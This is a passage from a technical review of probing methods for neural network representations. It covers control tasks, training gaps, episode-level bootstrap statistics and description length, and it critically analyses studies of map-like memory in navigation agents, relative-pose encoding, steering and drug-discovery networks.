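In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe on ELMo got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the control labels right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising the control labels. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy for excessive capacity, did not help.

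Selectivity can also distinguish networks with nearly equal scores. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% and the untrained network 96.3%, but their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

Later work questions how much one can conclude from this number. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control, so the ideal probe for the control would simply memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective one tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The researchers came to doubt that a control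 score depends only on the probe. The score also rises when a network makes word identities easy to read. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing between probes on one network than for ranking two networks.

Navigation has no vocabulary, so the researcher must find something else that recurs in both training and test data. Random labels for rooms won't work if the test rooms are new, since the probe has had no chance to learn their labels. Step numbers do recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has two controls for positions in a language model's reasoning that carry over well:

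- The origin control gives every position one fixed random label. In a navigation study, all frames from steps 100 to 109 might get "visible" and all frames from steps 110 to 119 "not visible". A probe can succeed only by reading the elapsed time from the memory state.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. It keeps the label frequencies at each step but breaks the connection with what the agent saw.

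That paper reuses the penalty chosen for the real probe in both controls, which is appropriate because the controls test that probe's capacity. A probe trained on an untrained network receives different inputs, so it needs its own penalty.

Shuffling labels without any such structure is a much weaker test. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses probes to predict a language model's final answer from its activity during reasoning. An attention probe was 88.0% accurate and a linear probe 31.9%. The same attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, about chance, and the researchers conclude that the probe reads out existing information instead of computing the answer. But even a very powerful probe can't generalise from patternless labels, so it would score at chance whether or not it could compute the real answer. The test is still useful for catching evaluation errors, such as picking the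 best of many probes on the test data.

For slowly changing facts, the researcher should swap whole label sequences between episodes of similar length instead of shuffling single frames. This keeps the labels smooth, so it also preserves the chance matches that smooth signals produce.

### Computing the gap

Training gaps of the same size can have quite different meanings. Suppose training raises R² from 0.80 to 0.90 for one fact and from 0.20 to 0.30 for another. Both gaps are 0.10. A useful second measure is the share of the remaining error that training removes:

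error removed = (s_trained − s_untrained) / (1 − s_untrained)

The share is 0.10/0.20 = 50% for the first fact and 0.10/0.80 = 12.5% for the second. The formula assumes that a perfect score is 1 and that the scale measures explained variation or correct answers. Correlations have to be squared first. If 0.80, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.30 were correlations, the shares would be 47% and 5%.

Neither measure is right for every purpose. The error share becomes unstable near a perfect score, where going from 0.990 to 0.995 also removes 50% of the error, but the difference may be noise. Readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer if the paper prints both raw scores.

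A single score can also hide differences in what can be decoded from the two networks. Nakamura and colleagues found cases where pretrained and random vision networks predicted brain activity about equally well but recovered different parts of it. Reporting reachability scores separately for points ahead of, beside and behind the agent could reveal such differences.

#### Why frames are not independent samples

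*LCLA* tested linear probes on 53,556 states from 215 episodes, about 249 per episode. If the probe overestimates the distance to the target at one step, it will probably do so at the next. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent samples such data are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number per episode and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same episode. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 53,556 states provide as much information as about 2,080 independent ones, and a standard error calculated from frames would be five times too small. For a fact that stays constant throughout an episode, ρ can approach 1, which reduces the equivalent number of independent states to about 215.

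#### A bootstrap over episodes and seeds

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. For a training gap, it has to resample whole episodes and also the networks:

1. Draw a new set of test episodes with replacement, as many as in the original set, and use the same set for all networks. If there are enough scenes, draw whole scenes instead, because episodes in one scene are also related.
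2. Draw the trained agents with replacement, and do the same for the untrained networks.
3. Recalculate each network's probe score on the drawn episodes, average the scores within each group, and subtract.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval.

In an invented example, three trained agents score 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66, and five untrained networks score 0.43, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51. The averages are 0.62 and 0.47, so the gap is 0.15. Variation between networks gives the gap a standard error of 0.027. If resampling the episodes alone gives 0.030, the two combine to √(0.027² + 0.030²) = 0.040, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.23. Bootstrapping over frames instead might have given an interval of 0.14 to 0.16.

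Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because a bootstrap over three networks underestimates the spread between them by about 18%. With four networks, the number of seeds per model that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used, the underestimate is about 13%. With only one trained agent, the interval reflects uncertainty about the gap for that agent and doesn't include variation between training runs.

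The procedure also keeps the fitted probes fixed, although different training episodes would have produced different probes. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured this effect in simulations of a test for whether a language model has seen a benchmark. A bootstrap with fixed probes raised false alarms in up to 9% of cases, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted them. Linear probes are quick to fit, so refitting them on resampled training episodes is usually feasible.

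Braun's paper also shows that treating an estimated baseline as exact can overstate significance. The method subtracts an estimated baseline from the probe's result. Across different data splits, this estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the distribution used for the significance test. After Braun included this variation, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The untrained score in a training gap is also an estimate, so the gap's interval should include the variation in that score.

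If training several agents takes too much compute, a researcher can compare one agent with many random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using a set of randomised networks as the null distribution, the range of results to expect without training. If 19 random networks all score below the trained one, the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. The paper also reports how many standard deviations separate the trained network from the random ones. This number shows how clearly they differ but is a poor guide to the size of the difference. It reached about 25 in the final layers of the language model Pythia-160m, although the paper says the trained layers improved only slightly on the random baseline in spatial information.

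#### When both scores are near the ceiling

If both networks score almost perfectly, subtracting one score from the other reveals little. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares two encoders by how well a probe can read an agent's position from their output. Linear probes scored 0.9977 and 0.9971, and small neural networks scored 0.9994 on both. The probes may still need different amounts of data to reach these scores. A learning curve can show this difference by plotting the probe score against the number of training episodes, for example 4, 8, 16 and 32.

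Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn the whole curve into one number. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the memory states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression. Both then fit the same probe to that block and use its predicted probabilities to compress the next one, refit the probe on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length in bits is

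L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | memory states)

where t_i is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, K is the number of possible labels and p_i is the probe fitted to the first t_i labels. A network from which the probe learns quickly has a shorter code.

Here is an invented example with a yes-or-no fact, 64 episodes and 100 frames from each.

| Episodes already sent | Episodes in the next block | Trained network, bits | Untrained network, bits |
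|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 4 | 200 | 360 |
| 8 | 8 | 280 | 560 |
| 16 | 16 | 400 | 720 |
| 32 | 32 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 64 | 1,920 | 2,840 |

In the last block, the networks differ by only 0.05 bits per label (0.20 compared with 0.25). But the untrained network's total is 48% longer because its probe needed more episodes to predict the labels well.

Voita and Titov tested description-length probing on ELMo and on a version with trained word embeddings but random layers above them. In part-of-speech tagging, ELMo had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the partly random version. The error share would also have shown this difference, since training the upper layers removes 49% of the errors. A stronger advantage of description length is its stability. The accuracy ranking of two ELMo layers changed with the probe's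 random seed, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

The formula gives the shortest possible code only if the labels are independent, so in navigation each block should consist of whole episodes with widely spaced frames. The absolute number of bits will still be inaccurate, but comparing two networks on the same frames remains useful. For a continuous quantity such as distance, a learning curve is simpler and usually sufficient.

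### What a paper should report

- which parts of the counterpart are random, how the researchers drew the weights, and how many draws they used
- who or what produced the replayed trajectories, and the label frequencies or spread along them
- the numbers of scenes, episodes and frames, and which scenes the agent had seen in training
- the probe family, standardisation and tuning range, with confirmation that they were the same for every network
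- raw scores for the trained and untrained networks next to the gap
- scores for label frequencies, raw pixels, sensor inputs, elapsed steps and at least one structured control task
- a confidence interval from whole episodes or scenes that includes the variation between networks
- a learning curve or description length if both scores are near the ceiling

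## What the comparison has shown about maps and other spatial knowledge in agents

Trained navigation agents can cross houses they have never seen without any component designed to build a map. They may still keep some kind of map in their recurrent memory, and a probe that recovers a floor plan from that memory would seem to show that they do. Wijmans and colleagues tested this idea by comparing PointNav agents that have no camera with untrained networks.

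### Agents that cannot see

A probe of an agent with a camera might read the layout of a room from traces of the current image. This cannot happen with a blind agent. At each step, it receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a number that drops below 0.5 when the goal is less than half a metre away. None of these inputs describes a wall. The agent can discover a wall only by trying to move forward and ending up in almost the same place, and this helps it later only if the discovery stays in its memory.

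The memory is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each layer has two lists of 512 numbers, h and c, so the full state has 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned scenes and tested them on 1,008 episodes in 18 other scenes. An episode lasts up to 2,000 steps, and each step moves the agent 0.25 metres or turns it by 10 degrees.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. The exact formula for SPL, success weighted by path length, is

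SPL = (1/N) Σ_i S_i · ℓ*_i / max(ℓ_i, ℓ*_i)

N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i is the length of its path, and ℓ*_i is the length of the shortest possible path. An agent that travels 16 metres to reach a goal 10 metres away scores 0.625 for that episode. (The appendix mistakenly has min instead of max in the formula, which would give every success full credit regardless of path length.) A hand-written rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits reaches an SPL of only 46%, even when an oracle chooses whether it turns left or right.

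Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the memory reaches by rebuilding it before each decision from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. The agents never had a memory that started mid-episode during training, so the experiment doesn't measure the span exactly. But agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 steps also performed worse than the unrestricted ones. An untrained LSTM with ordinary starting weights loses most of its input within tens of steps, so a memory this long is largely a result of training.

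### Giving one agent's memory to another

In the main experiment, an agent first navigates from a start S to a target T. A second agent of the same design then begins at S with a copy of the first agent's final memory state and has to reach T. The second agent, which Wijmans and colleagues call a "probe", is a complete navigator. It learns through reinforcement to use the copied memory, while the first agent stays unchanged. The test buildings are new to both agents, so anything specific the second agent knows about a building at the start comes from the first agent's journey.

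In one control, a second agent starts with all 3,072 numbers in its memory set to zero. In the other, another second agent receives the final state of an untrained LSTM that the researchers moved along the trained agent's path. This untrained network is fully random because these agents have no visual encoder to keep.

With the trained memory, the second agent reached an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The two agents must differ in more than the contents of their starting memory, although Wijmans and colleagues argue otherwise when they compare these scores. In their own results, the trained memory beat both controls by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success, so the agent with the empty memory had an SPL of about 72%. That is about 9 points better than the first agent, even though the agent with the empty memory knew no more about the building at the start.

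Part of this advantage comes from the choice of episodes. The second task is undefined if the first agent fails to reach T, so the researchers dropped those episodes, about 50 of the 1,008. The failures count as zero in the first agent's SPL of 62.9%, which would be 62.9/0.951, or 66.1%, without them. The second agent also starts with the heading that the first one had on arrival, although Wijmans and colleagues consider this uninformative for repeating the route. Roughly 6 points of the advantage remain without a clear explanation.

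The agents with the empty and trained memories have the same episodes and starting heading, so these advantages cancel out when we subtract one score from the other. We can therefore credit only about 13 points of the apparent 22-point improvement to what the first agent stored, which is still a large effect. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the experiment with five pairs of first and second agents, and the 95% interval around the 85.0% is ±1.6 points.

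The trained memory also worked equally well, within the margin of error, when the second agent had to go back from T to S. A list of actions to repeat would not be much use for that.

#### Whether untrained memory is really empty

The untrained memory was no better than the empty one on SPL. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that an LSTM's architecture alone does not produce useful representations of space, and that the ability to build them is "decidedly a learned behavior". A second measure in their appendix supports this conclusion slightly less clearly.

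It concerns excursions, stretches of a path that roughly form a loop. The researchers marked them by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of these. An excursion lasted 101 steps on average and covered 8.2 metres. A second agent that knows about a dead end should leave it out, so the researchers compared the two paths:

excursion removal = D(first, second) − D(second, first)

D(first, second) is the average distance, along walkable ground, from a point on the first agent's path to the nearest point on the second agent's path. If only the first agent walked into a dead end, the points in the dead end are far from the second path, but every point on the second path may still be close to the first. D(first, second) is then much larger than D(second, first).

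| Starting memory | Excursion removal, S to T | Excursion removal, T to S |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.21 ± 0.017 | 0.21 ± 0.004 |
| Untrained | 0.23 ± 0.009 | 0.25 ± 0.009 |
| Trained | 0.52 ± 0.014 | 0.51 ± 0.011 |

The trained memory more than doubles the score in both directions. But on the way back, the interval for the untrained memory is entirely above the one for the empty memory. The final state of a random LSTM therefore seems to contain a little usable information about the journey, most likely about its last few metres, where the return trip begins. The untrained memory's effect is at most about a seventh of the trained memory's.

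The larger difference between trained and untrained memory could come from two effects of training. Training makes the LSTM retain information for hundreds of steps, and it may also organise that information into something like a map. An ordinary untrained LSTM doesn't retain information for that long, so we can't tell from the comparison how much any map-like organisation contributes. A random LSTM with an artificially long memory would help separate the two effects. Setting the bias of its forget gates to 5 raises them to about 0.993, which leaves half of the original cell state after 100 steps. (The input gates would have to start lower, to stop the state from growing too large.) If second agents still gained nothing from this memory, retention alone would not be enough, and the case for a learned spatial format would be stronger.

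#### Shortcuts through unvisited space

Wijmans and colleagues also claim that the memory contains guesses about places the first agent never visited. In episodes where the first agent's route was less efficient than average, the second agent's path lay on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. They interpret this as evidence that the memory marks unexplored space as free, which would let the second agent, for example, cut across a room when the first had walked along two of its sides.

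This claim needs a figure for the two controls, which the text doesn't give. An agent with an empty memory doesn't know where the first agent went, so it will also stray from that path, perhaps by more. The distance of 0.32 metres shows that the second agent doesn't simply retrace the route, but not that it got the location of the free space from the copied memory. The second agent has also learned in its own training that the middle of a room is usually open.

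### Decoding a floor plan

The other experiment with an untrained control is closer to ordinary probing. Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder, a convolutional network that takes the 3,072 numbers and outputs a 96 by 96 grid of cells, each marked as free or blocked. It had to predict only the cells within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been. They trained it on 30 evenly spaced memory states from each episode and tested it on the final states from 5,000 episodes in buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoder.

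Their score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

IoU compares the set of cells that the decoder marks as free with the set that really are free. It is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the decoder marks 300 cells as free, 400 really are, and 200 are in both sets. Then 500 cells are in at least one set, so the IoU is 200/500, or 40%.

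The decoder for the trained memory reached an average IoU of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained memory. The decoders have the same architecture and both networks followed the same paths, so the 20-point gap is good evidence that training made the layout easier to recover. However, the recovered maps are still rough at an IoU of 32.5%.

Some of the content of the decoded maps comes from the decoder. When an agent has travelled close to one wall, the decoder often adds a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, though the agent may never have touched that second wall. The decoder was trained on many floor plans and has learned that corridors have two sides, so Wijmans and colleagues describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for such predictions. The untrained network's decoder could learn the same regularities, but it can apply them only if the network's state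 contains information about where the agent has been.

This suggests another simple baseline, a decoder that takes as input the sequence of positions the agent received from its sensor. That sequence contains everything the agent could know about the building, and every position in it is free space. The baseline would show whether the map is any easier to decode from the trained memory than from the sensor record. If the sequence gave a much higher IoU, we could describe the memory as a compressed and lossy record of the path. If the scores were similar, or the memory did better with few training episodes, it would be more natural to say that the agent has built a map.

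### Findings with a weaker control

The comparison with untrained memory covers the study's two main results, but not all its findings about the agents' memory. The best-known exception is the collision probe, which reached 98% accuracy. The probe is a linear classifier on the standardised memory state, fitted to a million samples and tested on 20,000 from other scenes. Its accuracy is compared only with the 50% expected from random guessing, not with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained LSTM. The appendix also does not give the proportion of samples that are collisions, so we don't know how well a constant answer would do.

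An untrained network would probably do well on this task, because even a random LSTM retains much of the information about the last action and the last two position readings, which together reveal a collision. A sparse version of the probe reached 96% with just 10 of the 3,072 numbers, which suggests that the trained network represents collisions compactly. But the researchers found those 10 by searching, and would have to run the same search on an untrained network to show that training is responsible.

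Wijmans and colleagues also decoded where the agent had been a given number of steps earlier. For its position 100 steps earlier, the average error was 1.0 metre. As a control, they trained decoders on memory states from a different, randomly chosen trajectory, and the error was 3.2 metres.

This control removes too much. The state from another trajectory lacks the agent's current position as well as its old one. The sensor supplies the current position at every step, and it is often a good clue to the old one. At step 100, for instance, the agent's position 100 steps ago is its starting point, and the decoder can work out the displacement from the latest sensor reading. An untrained LSTM on the same path would keep this clue but lose most of the older information. The difference between its error and 1.0 metre would better measure what the trained agent remembers.

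The same omission affects a finding about forgetting. The decoder makes larger errors for positions on excursions than for other positions, and the researchers conclude that the agent drops detours from its memory because they don't help it reach the goal. There are two simpler explanations. A decoder with little information will guess a fairly direct path, so its errors will be largest on loops even if the agent doesn't forget selectively. The error measure also divides by the distance between the old and current positions, which is small when the agent has returned to where it was. Both effects would also appear with an untrained memory. If its errors were just as unevenly distributed, the pattern would not be evidence of selective forgetting. The results on excursion removal don't settle this, because a second agent could leave out a detour because its memory records that the detour led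 nowhere.

### When the agent has a depth camera

The appendix repeats the map experiment with an existing PointNav agent that has a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible surface. The agent has a ResNet50 encoder and was trained on the Gibson collection of scanned buildings. The memory transplant would not work here because a sighted agent already takes nearly the shortest path, so the second agent has hardly any room to improve. The decoder is the only remaining test, and its results depend on the measure used.

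| Measure | Trained memory | Untrained memory |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained network scores higher on IoU, but the trained one scores higher on class-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on free and blocked cells. The untrained network's class-balanced accuracy is close to the 50% that guessing gives, so the decoder for its memory had learned very little about which cells were free.

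A decoder that marks every cell as free can still have a high IoU. If 43% of the cells are free, the intersection is 43% of the grid and the union is the whole grid, so the IoU is 43%. The balanced accuracy is 50%, because the decoder is right about all the free cells and none of the blocked ones. The untrained memory's scores are close to this pattern. The decoder for the trained memory has probably made a more informative map, but lost a little IoU by wrongly marking some free cells as blocked.

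On this reading, the sighted agent shows a training gap of about 9 points on the more suitable measure, though this result comes from a single trained agent. But Wijmans and colleagues consider the experiment inconclusive. They suspect that an agent with a camera needs a map less, since it can look at the room again, and that it may keep something sparser, such as a graph of connected places. A decoder trained to output a grid of cells could easily miss such a graph.

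The example also raises a question about the blind agents' map results, which are reported only as IoU. The decoder's training loss gave blocked cells three times as much weight as free ones, so an uncertain decoder will tend to predict "blocked", which lowers its IoU for free space. The decoder for the untrained memory is likely to be more uncertain, and this could explain part of the gap between 12.5% and 32.5%. Balanced accuracy for the blind agents, and the IoU of a map that marks every cell as free, would show how much. The transplant experiment does not have this problem, so its 13-point gap is stronger evidence of learned spatial memory in blind agents than the 20-point gap in IoU.

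### Relative pose in image-goal agents

*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* addresses a related question about a newer type of agent, which receives a photograph taken at its destination and has to go there. It helps the agent to know the relative pose, meaning how far away and in which direction the camera was when it took the picture. The agent isn't given this information during training, and the paper examines whether its visual encoder learns to estimate relative pose just from rewards for reaching the goal.

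A range of agents trained in 72 scanned buildings for 500 million steps each, and probes were then fitted to their frozen encoders. A pose estimate counts as correct if it is within 2 metres and 20 degrees, or, by a stricter standard, within 1 metre and 10 degrees. The probes use only the encoder's output, before it reaches the GRU, so the results don't measure memory.

The most useful comparisons are between encoders that share a design but differ in how they were trained. Each is a small convolutional network that receives the current image and the goal image stacked on top of each other. Some agents learned in a simulator that lets them slide along a wall when they hit it, which makes navigation easier, while others had to stop and turn. The table gives each agent's success rate without sliding.

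| How the encoder learned | Success | Pose within 1 m, 10° | Pose within 2 m, 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, with another agent's frozen memory and policy | 0.0% | 5.8% | 22.9% |
| From scratch, with another agent's memory and policy, fine-tuned | 6.1% | 7.2% | 26.1% |
| From scratch, without sliding | 31.7% | 12.5% | 31.9% |
| With sliding, then fine-tuned with a new memory and policy | 38.5% | 18.6% | 41.6% |
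| With sliding | 54.6% | 18.4% | 41.6% |
| With sliding, then the whole agent fine-tuned | 65.7% | 18.2% | 41.4% |

The table partly supports the reported correlation between navigation and pose estimation across all the agents. But the comparison lacks an encoder with random weights, so we can't tell how much of the 41.6% emerged through navigation training.

The first row is the nearest substitute. That agent never reached a single goal, yet the probe got 22.9% of poses right within the looser limits. If we use this as the baseline, training with sliding raised the score by 18.7 points and training without it by 9.0. But this encoder was trained for 500 million steps through a memory and policy that could not adapt to it, which may have left it better or worse than random weights. In Norton's experiments with Atari games, random encoders retained the positions of the ball and paddles, so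 an untrained encoder might do rather well here too.

The researchers also probed DINOv2, which had no navigation training and encoded the two images separately. The probe got 34.0% right within 2 metres and 20 degrees, slightly more than the 31.9% for the encoder trained to navigate without sliding. The two encoders differ in architecture, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of navigation training, but DINOv2's result shows that a score in the low thirties doesn't require any. Another encoder reached 96.8%, but the researchers rightly treat that result as not comparable because the encoder had been pretrained on relative pose, which is what the probe measures.

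A baseline without any images would be just as helpful. The probes also had to predict what share of the goal image is visible from the agent's position, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the true value. A fixed answer can therefore be correct across a range 0.1 wide. Eleven such ranges cover 0 to 1, so at least one must contain at least an eleventh of the cases, and a probe that always gave the best fixed answer would score at least 9%. The encoder in the first row scored 6.7%, and the agents that encode the two images separately scored between 13.2% and 16.1%. Some of these encoders may have supplied very little information about visibility.

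The missing controls matter less for the comparison between the two simulator settings. Both encoders have the same design and would have started from the same range of random weights, so their untrained scores should be about equal and cancel out. The difference of nearly 10 points between 41.6% and 31.9% is decent evidence that sliding changed what the encoder learned, though it comes from only one agent of each kind. The researchers suggest that agents without sliding get stuck so often that they seldom see the goal from nearby, which gives them few chances to learn how the two images relate.

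### Following a probe score through training

Training a navigation agent can take billions of steps. Researchers can test checkpoints saved between the untrained network and the finished agent to find out when a probe can first read a fact from the network and whether navigation improves at the same time.

The last two rows of the table are a small example of this. The researchers took the agent that had learned with sliding, trained it for another 100 million steps without sliding, and probed its encoder before and after. Success rose from 54.6% to 65.7%, but the probe detected no improvement in relative pose (the score was 41.6% before and 41.4% after). Before the additional training, the agent mostly failed by running out of time far from the goal, probably because it had learned to slide along obstacles and now got stuck on them. This suggests that it had to learn to move differently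 and that its encoder was already good enough.

The intermediate measurement shows that success and pose score do not always rise together. The researchers could easily have concluded that they do if they had compared only the finished agent with an untrained one, because the finished agent had both high success and a raised pose score.

A full series would begin with the step-0 checkpoint and use the same replayed trajectories for every checkpoint, with a fresh probe for each.

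Probing the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues throughout training could help to separate a long memory from a map. Over the 2 billion training steps, a researcher would track the average value of the forget gates, the decoder's balanced accuracy, and the benefit to a second agent that receives the memory. If the decoder improved as soon as the gates opened and then levelled off, most of the map would come from retaining the path. If it kept improving long after the gates had settled, training would have to be changing how the memory arranges what it retains. The timing would not prove that the agent uses the map, because many parts of the network change at once during training, but it would show which explanation to test by intervening directly on the memory.

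## What each outcome does and does not show

Comparing probe scores for a trained agent and its untrained counterpart has four possible outcomes. The probe can score much higher on the trained agent, high on both, low on both, or higher on the untrained network. A high score is one clearly above what the probe achieves from label frequencies or elapsed steps alone.

Failing to detect a gap does not show that the scores are equal. If the measured gap is 0.02 and its 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.10, training may have had no effect or may have helped moderately. To claim that the scores are practically equal, the researcher should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, say 0.05, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

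### The trained agent scores well above the untrained one

This outcome supports the claim that training made the fact easier to read, for this type of probe and along these paths. Without further evidence, it does not show that the agent learned the fact because its task required it, or that the agent uses the fact to choose its actions.

#### Whether the task was the cause

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested whether a probe could predict the tense of a sentence's main verb. One group of networks saw only training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. For the simplest network, which adds up word embeddings, the probe still got 82.2% of test sentences right, where guessing would give 50%. When that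 network was instead trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the probe got 82.4% right.

Much of the score came from the networks' pretrained embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the full data with randomly initialised embeddings, the tense score fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. The original trained network would probably have scored far above a fully random control, and a reader could easily have attributed that gap to the sentence task.

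For a navigation agent, a counterpart with the same pretrained encoder removes this confusion, but it cannot separate the effects of several objectives within navigation training. Some agents learn to predict depth or their own movement while they learn to navigate, and the gap between the agent and its counterpart then reflects those objectives as well as the reward.

A stricter test could follow the design of the past-tense experiment. A researcher would train a second agent in rooms without furniture, then probe both agents for reachability in furnished rooms. If the second agent shows the same gap over its untrained counterpart, the need to avoid furniture did not cause it. This would require another full training run.

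#### Whether the agent uses the fact

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) shows how far a probe score and behaviour can diverge. Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested four robot-arm policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. They changed only the instruction, naming a different object that the robot could also see and reach. In simulation, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, two of the policies went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

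Linear probes on the same two policies nevertheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The policies also responded to some changes in the instruction. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence reduced one policy's success on these simulated tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%.

The probes' task was easy because they read the network's activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, which include the object's name. A network with random weights would probably have done well too, but Jiang and colleagues did not test one. The scores were near the ceiling both before and after the policies learned the robot tasks, so that stage of training produced hardly any gap. The study is therefore good evidence that decodable information need not control behaviour, but it doesn't show this for information that training made easier to decode. iSEE comes closer to that case,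 since its ObjectNav agent had a large training gap for reachability but succeeded more often after the team removed the reachability units.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for the reason by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the actions, using the attention weights and the vectors those weights multiply. For one policy, the instruction's estimated share was 25.6% to 27.9% on one family of simulated benchmarks and about 1.7% on another. They do not claim to have found a causal mechanism.

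Their behavioural test can be applied to ObjectNav with little extra work. The researcher starts the agent twice from the same spot, once with "sofa" as the goal and once with "television". If the agent takes the same path both times although the two objects lie in different directions, we learn little about what guides it from a probe that reads the goal category from its memory.

#### Steering as a causal test

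Removing units shows what an agent loses without them. Steering instead adds a chosen pattern to the network's activity and measures whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. The usual recipe takes the difference between two averages:

d = mean(h | fact present) − mean(h | fact absent)

h̃ = h + αd

A natural reference point for the strength α is 1, where the shift moves the average state without the fact to the average state with it. Much larger values can push the network into states it never reaches by itself, and its reaction there is weaker evidence of how it normally operates.

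In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) applied this to agents that follow written route instructions. One agent, AwareVLN, sometimes writes out its reasoning before it acts. It did so in about 12% of decisions with its usual camera and about 3% with a lower fisheye camera. The researchers computed d from states in which the agent reasoned and states in which it acted directly, then added d at one layer.

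| Strength α | Reasoning with the mean-difference vector | Reasoning with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |

The effect is already large at α = 1, so it does not depend on extreme states. The random vector is a weaker control than it looks. Makowski and colleagues don't say whether it had the same length as the mean-difference vector, and a random direction in a large network usually has little overlap with the few directions in which activity normally varies. The difference between two randomly chosen states, rescaled to the length of the mean-difference vector, would be a stronger control.

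They also tested concepts closer to navigation in another agent, DualVLN. They found neurons whose output favours words such as "forward" or "left", and held their activity at fixed values. Promoting "left" over "right" raised the share of left turns by 7.8% and lowered that of right turns by 3.0%. Promoting "forward" over turning raised forward movement by only 3.2%, while left turns fell by 19.3%. The agent's own output uses arrow symbols instead of these words, so the concepts probably come from the language model it was built from. Most changes went in the predicted direction, but each experiment covered only five episodes.

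The study's most striking result, a rise in success on a real robot from 37.2% to 74.4%, is its least informative as a causal test. The researchers applied steering only after an operator had seen the agent fail, so the second figure includes every unaided success and could not have been lower than the first. The percentages fit 43 trials, with 16 unaided successes and 16 rescues from 27 failures. Some of those rescues might have happened anyway if the robot had been given a second chance without steering, but the trials did not test this.

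In an agent as simple as iSEE's, part of the steering test needs no simulation at all. The policy layer is linear, so each action a has a list of weights w_a, and adding αd to the memory state changes that action's score by exactly

Δ(score of a) = α · (w_a · d)

Let d be the difference between states with a free path ahead and states with a blocked one. If the agent uses whether the path is free to choose its next action, adding d to a state should raise the score of "forward" relative to the turns by more than most state differences of the same length do. The two groups should be alike in other respects, such as the direction of the target, or d will contain those differences too. Later effects pass through the recurrent memory, so measuring them requires running the agent.

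### Both networks score high

If a probe recovers a fact as accurately from the untrained network's memory as from the trained one's, researchers can't credit training with the score. This result doesn't show that training taught the network nothing, or even that it taught the network nothing about that subject.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) gives a clear example from outside navigation. It studies SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. The network's reward during training was a standard measure of drug-likeness. Linear probes then predicted this measure and ten other properties from the network's 256-number internal representation of each of 32,054 molecules.

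The probe for drug-likeness reached an R² of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one with the same architecture. Training improved R² most for molecular flexibility, by 0.036, and the untrained network was slightly better on size and weight. Yet the trained policy generates molecules with high reward and the untrained one can't. A S and colleagues conclude that their probes were insensitive to what training had accomplished, and that nobody should use such probes as evidence of learned chemistry.

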